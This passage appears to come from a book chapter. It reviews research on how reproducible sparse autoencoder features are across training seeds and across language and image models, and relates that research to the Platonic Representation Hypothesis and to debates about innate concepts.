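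### Thirty per cent or seventy-five?

The best-known comparison is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They matched the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. For a smaller pair trained on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, even though both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

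Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words, so anyone who studied only the second SAE would have missed the first latent.

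Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the others. The average was about 75%. This is the same kind of quantity as Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since both give the share of latents that we should expect to find again in another run. But the settings were very different:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
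|---|---|---|---|
| Latents found again | 30% | 42% | About 75% |
| Network | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Latents in the SAE | About 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| What has to match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, the same network and number of latents that Paulo and Belrose used. At one layer, 57% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. Those shares are close to GPT-2's, so the average was probably similar too, and well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The network and number of latents can't explain that gap, but the looser matching rule and the different type of activations may explain some of it.

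Dictionary size also affects agreement between runs, but the effect varies. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. At the same Pythia layer, Gerasimov and colleagues found that when the number of latents doubled to 65,536, the share that almost never reappeared rose from 10% to 47%. But with 65,536 latents in the larger model Gemma-2 2B, the share was about 2% at all three layers they tested. Because repeatability varies this much, both the 30% and 75% figures should be quoted with their settings.

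### What the unstable latents do

In the GPT-2 experiment, about half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and up to a tenth were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

Unstable latents tend to detect spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran". Stable ones are more likely to detect a phrase such as "no longer", a grammatical category such as reflexive pronouns, or a topic. In descriptions of the latents written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Given only the description, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

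Unstable latents also have less effect on the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than switching off the stable latents did. This makes sense if training more reliably finds directions that greatly reduce the error, whatever its starting point.

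The unstable latents are more than noise, however. Different runs may be dividing the same space along different axes, as they did with the artificial data described earlier. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of the space covered by one run's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among those of another run. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable directions in one run worked about as well in others.

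The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker than for the artificial data, where the unstable features all lay in a plane within a 32-dimensional space. By the researchers' measure, GPT-2's unstable latents cover the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and any two spaces that large will overlap a good deal. The classifier's success suggests that the unstable latents do share a particular region. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that every unstable latent results from an arbitrary choice of axes.

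### ReLU or TopK?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs using ReLU and a penalty agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, but the ReLU dictionaries were less accurate. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, came in between on stability:

| Sparsity rule | Latents active | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
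|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The loss functions may explain this. If two descriptions of an input each use 64 latents and have the same error, the TopK loss is the same for both. With a penalty, the loss is lower for the one with less total activity, just as it was lower for one set of axes than another in the plane. The penalty therefore leaves fewer equally good solutions for different runs to reach.

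But Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, TopK SAEs were more consistent, scoring 0.80 on activations from a language model. They argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency, and that it should be a standard test of any SAE.

Their score can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because it is the average cosine of the matched pairs. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. This doesn't explain why the two teams rank ReLU and TopK differently. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention a suggestion that the SAEs had different numbers of dead latents. A dead latent never activates, so training does little to move it towards a counterpart in another run. Some researchers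 leave such latents out. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a latent as alive only if its encoder weights and decoder direction point at least roughly the same way.

### Does more data help?

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. For Gemma-2 2B, the results were:

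| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that lets some inputs use more latents than others, as long as the average stays the same. Reconstruction improved much sooner than the matches did. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, although hardly any of the BatchTopK latents matched. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

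These results compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data rather than from different seeds, and the runs may not have been independent. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, two of which have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, SAEs trained from different seeds might agree even less than these did.

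Ghosh and colleagues' theorem about convergence, mentioned earlier, compares an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data with one trained on all of it, as the total grows. It has four conditions:

- **Same goal:** both runs use the same design and loss, and their data come from the same distribution.
- **Representative data:** as the data grow, the loss measured on each sample approaches the true average loss for every possible setting of the weights.
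- **Successful training:** each run gets close to the lowest loss possible on its data.
- **Identifiability:** every solution with the lowest true loss has the same features, apart from their order.

More data helps with the second condition but not the fourth, and Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this limits how far more data can reduce instability. When they increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

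### Do matching latents do the same job?

Two latents can point in similar directions but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested whether matching latents have similar effects on a network's output. Li removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another SAE. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

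Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs whose directions were left random, so the test isn't easy to pass by luck.

Li also gives a formula for how much two latents' contributions differ at the layer itself:

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine of the two directions, *ρ* measures how closely the latents' activations agree across the parts of the images, and *r* is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If the formula gives at most 0.25, the pair will almost always pass the full test. Two latents that only just match by the usual rule, with *c* = 0.7, give 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6 even if they are active in exactly the same places and equally strongly, which is well above the limit. Identical directions with *ρ* = 0.7 give the same result.

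A cosine of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, but it doesn't mean one can replace the other. If language models behave like these image networks, the figures of 30% and 75% both overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

### Can the features be broken down further?

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, it might not contain the network's basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features can be divided into smaller ones). They tested SAEs of different sizes and concluded that small ones are incomplete and large ones are not atomic.

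To test completeness, they took latents from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had nothing similar and did worse on text where that latent was active.

Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination. If blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1, their sum has length 1.41. The sparsity penalty for a blue square is then 1 + 1 = 2 with two latents, but only 1.41 with a single "blue square" latent. Under TopK, using one latent instead of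 two leaves room for another. Peng and colleagues' argument against inventing the word "sidewalktree" depended on having a limited number of words, whereas a large SAE has many spare latents.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. It learned to represent each direction using about four entries from a smaller dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

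This decomposition of EINSTEIN looks like the classical theory's definition of BACHELOR, and it has a similar weakness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be missing. The decomposition also doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein out of these parts. The Einstein direction might lie close to the science direction because the network treats Einstein as a scientist. Fodor similarly thought that one concept could imply another without containing it. Leask and colleagues do show that an entry in an SAE's dictionary needn't be a primitive, and that the dictionary size the researcher chooses partly determines which features get their own entry.

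### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent from text that activated it, then measured how well the description predicted which other words would activate the latent.

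For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random network as for the trained one. They were close to useless in a control where the same word received a new random vector each time it appeared. The control helps explain the random network's result, because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe.

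In the trained networks, though, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues argue that high scores for descriptions can't show that SAEs have learned something about trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing about them. An untrained image network can likewise contain units that respond to faces, so finding a feature that people recognise is not enough to show that the network learned it.

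Training the SAE again with another seed is a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had accurate descriptions. With the trained GPT-2, a large share were stable under the same conditions. The stable latents therefore seem to depend on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training.

### Is a more stable dictionary a truer one?

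Researchers have tried many ways to make SAEs more consistent. Some combine the dictionaries from several runs or train two SAEs together to learn similar features. Others order the latents by importance or train the SAE on text the language model generated.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prominent proposal, the archetypal SAE, in which each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, rather than pointing anywhere as in an ordinary SAE. To make this practical, the researchers grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the clusters' centres. On the image network DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.93 for the archetypal SAE, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE.

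Brzozowski and Chung argue that this improvement came from the starting point. Every archetypal SAE in the comparison started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before any training. They repeated the comparison and added an ordinary SAE that started from the same centres. The table gives the average distance between matched directions, which is 1 minus their cosine:

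| | Images (DINOv2) | Text (Pythia-160M) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most consistent of the three. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on the text model, the runs converged more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs, measured from each direction to its nearest neighbour, was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The tests were small, covering one layer of one language model and pictures of rabbits, but they reveal a serious flaw in the original comparison. Agreement also can't be all that matters, because researchers could get it perfectly by using the same seed every time.

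Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs end with similar features, from stabilisation, where they start with different features and converge. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data are guiding the runs towards the same features. But even runs that converge may do so because of a bias in the method, like the one that made the sparse learner consistently choose the wrong axes for the corners of a square.

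Song and colleagues' work with artificial data shows why accuracy needs its own test. They made data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three features present at a time. A TopK SAE that kept three latents active recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAEs were the more stable, but that alone doesn't make their features more accurate. (The TopK SAE also had the advantage of the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.)

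Some evidence for the archetypal SAE's accuracy doesn't depend on comparing runs. Fel and colleagues made images that each contained four objects from a known set, such as different gems, and checked whether the SAE had a latent for each object. With DINOv2, the best latent for an object correctly indicated whether it was present about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE. If an image contains four of 20 possible objects, a latent that never activates is right 80% of the time, so 81% is a weak result. The archetypal SAE's advantage is therefore substantial, at least for simple images with a known number of objects.

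Gerasimov and colleagues took a more direct approach. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its latents were slightly easier to describe, but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether switching off latents removes a particular concept. During the further training, some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, so some features that a single run is likely to miss may still be useful for describing what the network represents.

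## Do different models share the same features?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same network differ in many of their features. So when SAEs trained on two networks find different features, the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the networks. Researchers also use "sharing features" in several senses. Two networks might have matching individual features, hold the same information divided along different axes, or only represent the same inputs as similar.

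### Three kinds of agreement

Matching individual features is the strictest standard. Researchers usually run the same inputs through two networks and check how closely a feature's activations correlate with those of its best match in the other network, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons.

A looser standard is whether two networks' features span the same subspace. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of each network's activations such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Suppose one network has a neuron for redness, *r*, and another for smallness, *s*, which vary independently and by the same amount. A second network has neurons for *r* + *s* and *r* − *s*. No neuron in one network correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. But the sum of the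 second network's neurons is 2*r* and their difference is 2*s*, so the canonical correlations are both 1. SVCCA, a common version, first discards directions along which the activations hardly vary.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't match neurons or directions at all. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then checks whether the two networks rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose network A gives a tomato the activations (3, 4), a cherry (4, 3) and a lime (4, −3). Network B has three neurons and gives them (5, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The table shows the cosine similarities, with network A above the diagonal and network B below it:

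| | Tomato | Cherry | Lime |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tomato | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Cherry | 0.80 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Lime | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

In both networks, the tomato and cherry are the most similar pair, followed by the cherry and lime, then the tomato and lime, so the rank correlation is 1. With only three pairs, two random rankings would match one time in six, so researchers use hundreds or thousands of inputs.

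Rotating a network's axes changes every neuron's activations but none of these similarities. Stretching an axis can change the similarities, even though the network still contains the same information. If we doubled the activations of network A's first neuron, the similarity of the tomato and lime would rise from 0 to 0.58, but the network's canonical correlation with the original would still be 1. Two networks can therefore match perfectly by canonical correlation and still differ in how similar they make two objects.

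### Pairing features across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of SAE features between language models. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the directions of the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, the directions of their partners should be close together in the other.

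The middle layers agreed most. Between one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the latents at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. So the subspaces matched much better than the detailed pattern of similarities did.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that respond to related words. These are the SVCCA scores for two pairs of models:

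| Group | Pythia-70m and 160m | Shuffled pairs | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Only the result for countries in the Gemma models could easily be due to chance.

These scores typically cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents were matched to the same one. Shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing matters, but it can't show that the other 80% of the features agree. The models in each comparison were also similar to begin with, since they came from the same developer and used the same tokenizer.

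More reassuringly, Lan and colleagues found very low similarity scores when they compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs from one with randomised weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs from untrained networks also have features that people can describe, so this control helps to rule out agreement that comes only from the words in the text.

Some of the disagreement must come from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-70m from different seeds had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' features are weakly universal, meaning that they are arranged similarly but many appear in only one SAE.

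Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to compare transformers with Mambas, language models that don't use the attention mechanism of transformers. They found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other, so a shared architecture can't be the only reason that language models share features.

### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models, which avoids having to match separate dictionaries. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for image networks in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, and *SPARC* (2026) extended the idea to networks that handle both images and text.

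Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary on four language models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with between one and two billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. All four models read the same text. Because they split words differently, the researchers use only positions where every model has just finished the same stretch of text.
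2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into scores for the same 32,768 latents.
3. The method rescales the scores, so that no model dominates, and adds them up. The 128 latents with the highest totals become active for all four models. Half the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
4. Each model has its own decoder. From one model's latent activations, the decoders have to reconstruct that model's activations and those of the other three.

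The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation as a separate SAE for each model. After training, Ognev and colleagues selected latents for each model separately. On average, 59 of the 128 latents selected for each model were common to all four. The median correlation between two models' activations of a shared latent was 0.79, compared with 0.45 when the researchers matched separately trained SAEs from different models.

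The second figure overstates the difference between the models. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds reached a median of only 0.77, so separately trained SAEs don't match perfectly even on the same model.

### How much sharing does the method impose?

The 0.79 could overstate how similar the models are, because the training rewards them for using the latents in the same way. This effect can be large. In Ognev and colleagues' tests of SPARC, the median correlation was 0.94 when the models selected latents together and zero when each model selected alone. Even then, the models agreed on a core of roughly 7,600 latents, but not on the rarely used ones that made up most of the dictionary.

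When Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to reconstruct the other models' activations in an earlier version, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Even then, the training influenced the result, because the models had to work with jointly selected latents. Randomly reassigning the latents brought the correlation to about zero and the number of shared selections to about three, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, but the training still might.

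The decoders provide a check that doesn't depend on which latents are active. For the latents that all four models used, SVCCA between the models' directions was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled latents, and RSA was 0.31, compared with zero. The directions do agree, but much less than the activations suggest. Scores for how well latents capture their inputs and influence the output also differed, with average correlations of only about 0.5 between models.

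A shared dictionary can also overstate how many features models share, because each model has its own encoder, which can rotate and stretch that model's axes to fit the dictionary. A network with neurons for *r* + *s* and *r* − *s* could use a latent for redness without having a separate feature for it. The dictionary's sparsity limits this problem somewhat, because a model whose natural axes were very different would need more than 128 latents to describe its activations well. The small loss in accuracy suggests that one set of axes suits all four models reasonably well. But many dictionaries can describe one model about equally well, so this doesn't show that each model uses the shared axes.

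### A model the dictionary never saw

Testing a new model seems to avoid the problem of imposed agreement. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected four language models to a shared 3,072-dimensional space and trained a single SAE on it. They then connected a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, without changing the space or the SAE.

The Jaccard index measures agreement between two models as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. Each model had 32 active latents at a time, so two models that share 24 have 40 active between them and an index of 24/40 = 0.6. The average index was 0.59 to 0.61 for pairs of the original models and 0.60 to 0.61 for pairs that included OLMo. Two random selections would score about 0.001 or less.

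The SAE wasn't trained on OLMo, so Kim and colleagues trained an adapter to make OLMo's vectors resemble the average of the other models' vectors for the same text. The SAE then received vectors that already looked like its training data. The overlap of 0.6 therefore shows that the adapter works, but it isn't independent evidence that OLMo has the same features.

The adapter's success on new text is better evidence. Kim and colleagues gave the models 3,600 texts of kinds they hadn't used for training and checked whether a text's vector from one model was closest to the vector for the same text from another. For OLMo, it was 61–69% of the time, compared with less than 0.03% for guessing. A mostly fixed translation couldn't do this unless the models encoded much of the same information in compatible ways.

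In another test, they passed one model's translated activations to the upper layers of another. The combined model predicted the same next token as the second model running alone 72–88% of the time. This was at least 7.5 percentage points more often than the two original models agreed, so the second model's upper layers could use much of what the first had computed.

But Kim and colleagues chose models they already knew were compatible. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map from its activations to Llama's and tested whether the map could pick out the right text from 4,096. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept, and at most 5% for those they rejected. The high agreement between the chosen models therefore doesn't rule out large differences between language models in general, or at least differences that a linear map can't remove.

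### Copies that differ only in their seed

The models in these studies differ in size, data and design, so it is hard to tell why their features match or differ. A cleaner test compares copies of one model trained from different random seeds. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and his colleagues trained SAEs on two such copies of a one-layer transformer. The SAE features matched better between the copies than the neurons did.

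McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested a larger model, Pythia-70m. In an experiment described in the accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann applied an SAE trained on one of nine copies of the model to the activations of the others. From the second block onwards, the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then rotated each copy's activations to match those of the copy the SAE was trained on as closely as possible, and the same SAE explained 85–99% of their variation.

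We would expect this if the residual stream has no preferred axes. McCann also found that the rotations looked random. By a standard measure, the distance between a random rotation in *d* dimensions and no rotation is close to √(2*d*), which is 32 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The rotations in the experiment averaged 31.99.

However, successful reconstruction after a rotation doesn't show that the copies have the same individual features. When McCann gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and correlations as real activations, it still explained 94–98% of the variation. The SAE may have reconstructed the rotated activations well just because they had a similar overall shape. McCann also appears to have fitted and tested the rotations on the same batch of activations. A rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, so a test on new text would be more convincing.

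McCann also found that SAEs trained separately on the copies had closely matching directions even without a rotation to align them, with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93. This is puzzling because, if the copies differ by a random rotation, the closest match for a typical latent should have a cosine of only about 0.2. McCann's post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, as in the flawed comparison of archetypal SAEs.

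van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the models needed for a better test. They trained Pythia with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Researchers could train several SAEs on each copy and compare the agreement between SAEs from different copies with the agreement between SAEs from the same copy. Only the gap between the two would reflect differences between the models. The comparison should also allow for a rotation and for unstable latents that share a region of the space without matching individually, as Gerasimov and colleagues found within one model.

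### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are like shadows of the same reality, and a network that models either well enough should learn to represent that reality.

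Huh and colleagues mostly measured which inputs networks treat as similar. To compare an image network with a language model, they used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists.

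Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on many tasks agreed with one another more than weaker ones did. Better language models also agreed more with image networks, though the language models had learned only from text. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected from random lists of ten, but the networks still disagreed about more than eight of the ten neighbours on average.

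Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **More tasks:** fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.
- **Larger networks:** if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- **A preference for simplicity:** networks tend to find simple solutions, and this narrows the choice further.

They also give a mathematical account of what the networks might converge on. Some networks learn to give similar vectors to things that often occur together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity of two things *a* and *b* in such a network depends on:

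log [*P*(*a* and *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Suppose yellow and green each occur in 10% of scenes, and both occur in 4%. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1%, so their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on descriptions could both learn this value. But the proof assumes that pictures and descriptions preserve all the information about the underlying events. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a sentence such as "I believe in free speech" is hard to convey in a picture.

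In 2025, Rishi Jha and his colleagues found further evidence that different models share features. They trained a system to translate between the vectors of different text models without giving it any pairs of vectors for the same text, so it had to rely on similarities in how the two models arranged their vectors. Its translations had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct vectors. However, all the models had learned from text, so this is weaker evidence on whether different kinds of experience lead to the same representation.

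### Does the convergence survive correction?

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without having more in common. With canonical correlation analysis, two wide networks can even get a perfect score when their activations are unrelated. This happens because, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some weighted sum of its activations can almost always reproduce any pattern across those inputs. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

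In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two networks, recalculated the scores in the same way, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. For measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, most of the apparent convergence disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, even when one used images and the other text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers call their more modest view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

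In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), A. Sophia Koepke and her colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours between image and language networks fell substantially when they compared millions of examples instead of a thousand. In a small collection, a picture of a spaniel may have only a few other dogs for neighbours, so two networks need only recognise dogs to agree. In a collection of millions, they have to agree about which spaniels are most alike. Koepke and her colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories more than fine detail.

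The training task also matters. In 2025 Laure Ciernik and her colleagues compared image networks across many datasets. Two networks' similarity on one dataset better predicted their similarity on another when the networks were trained without labels than when they were trained to classify images or match them to text. A single similarity score for a pair of networks can therefore be misleading.

These studies still allow for a weaker form of convergence. Different networks often group inputs in similar ways, and some store compatible information that a simple map can translate from one network to another. There is much less evidence that they share individual features, which would matter most for a claim about shared primitives.

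### From universality to innateness

In their argument from universality, Laurence and Margolis take concepts that people share despite very different experiences as a sign of innate structure. But learners can develop the same features without starting with them. For example, different artificial neural networks trained on images learn curve detectors.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how likely a learned concept is to be universal. Call that probability *q*, and suppose that an innate concept is certain to be universal. Finding that a concept is universal then multiplies the odds that it is innate by 1/*q*. If *q* is 0.1, the odds rise tenfold. If *q* is 0.9, they rise by only about 11%, so universality is hardly evidence of innateness. The evidence from networks suggests that *q* is high for features that are very useful for describing almost any data of a given kind. It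 doesn't suggest that *q* is high for every feature, since only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts in copies trained from other seeds.

A rationalist can reply that the networks have had similar experiences. The copies of Pythia read the same text, and most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, whereas the Munduruku and American schoolchildren have grown up in very different surroundings. A proper test of the argument would compare networks that learned from different data. The comparisons of image and language networks come closest, and there the agreement is limited. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, propose also looking for shared features in models that have each learned a single language. If such models agreed, a common language couldn't explain it, although their texts would still describe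 the same world.

Language models also learn from human writing. If humans have an innate tendency to think in terms of objects, agents and emotions, their writing will reflect it, and several models could learn features for emotions from that writing. Agreement between language models therefore can't show that human concepts need no innate basis. This objection is weaker for networks trained on images, though people choose what to photograph and often supply the labels.

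A rationalist might argue that different networks learn similar features partly because of their architecture and learning algorithm, which are not themselves learned. An empiricist can accept this, since a standard transformer has nothing built in that is specific to faces, numbers or other minds.

The better rationalist response is to look for universals that the data don't explain. When Chughtai and colleagues' networks could solve a problem with different features, networks trained from different seeds learned different ones. If people everywhere learned the same features in a case like this, a general learning mechanism and a common world would be a poor explanation. Universal expectations that persist against a learner's experience, like those of the chicks raised with teleporting objects, would be even stronger evidence for the rationalist. Agreement between networks trained on ordinary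 data doesn't explain such expectations.
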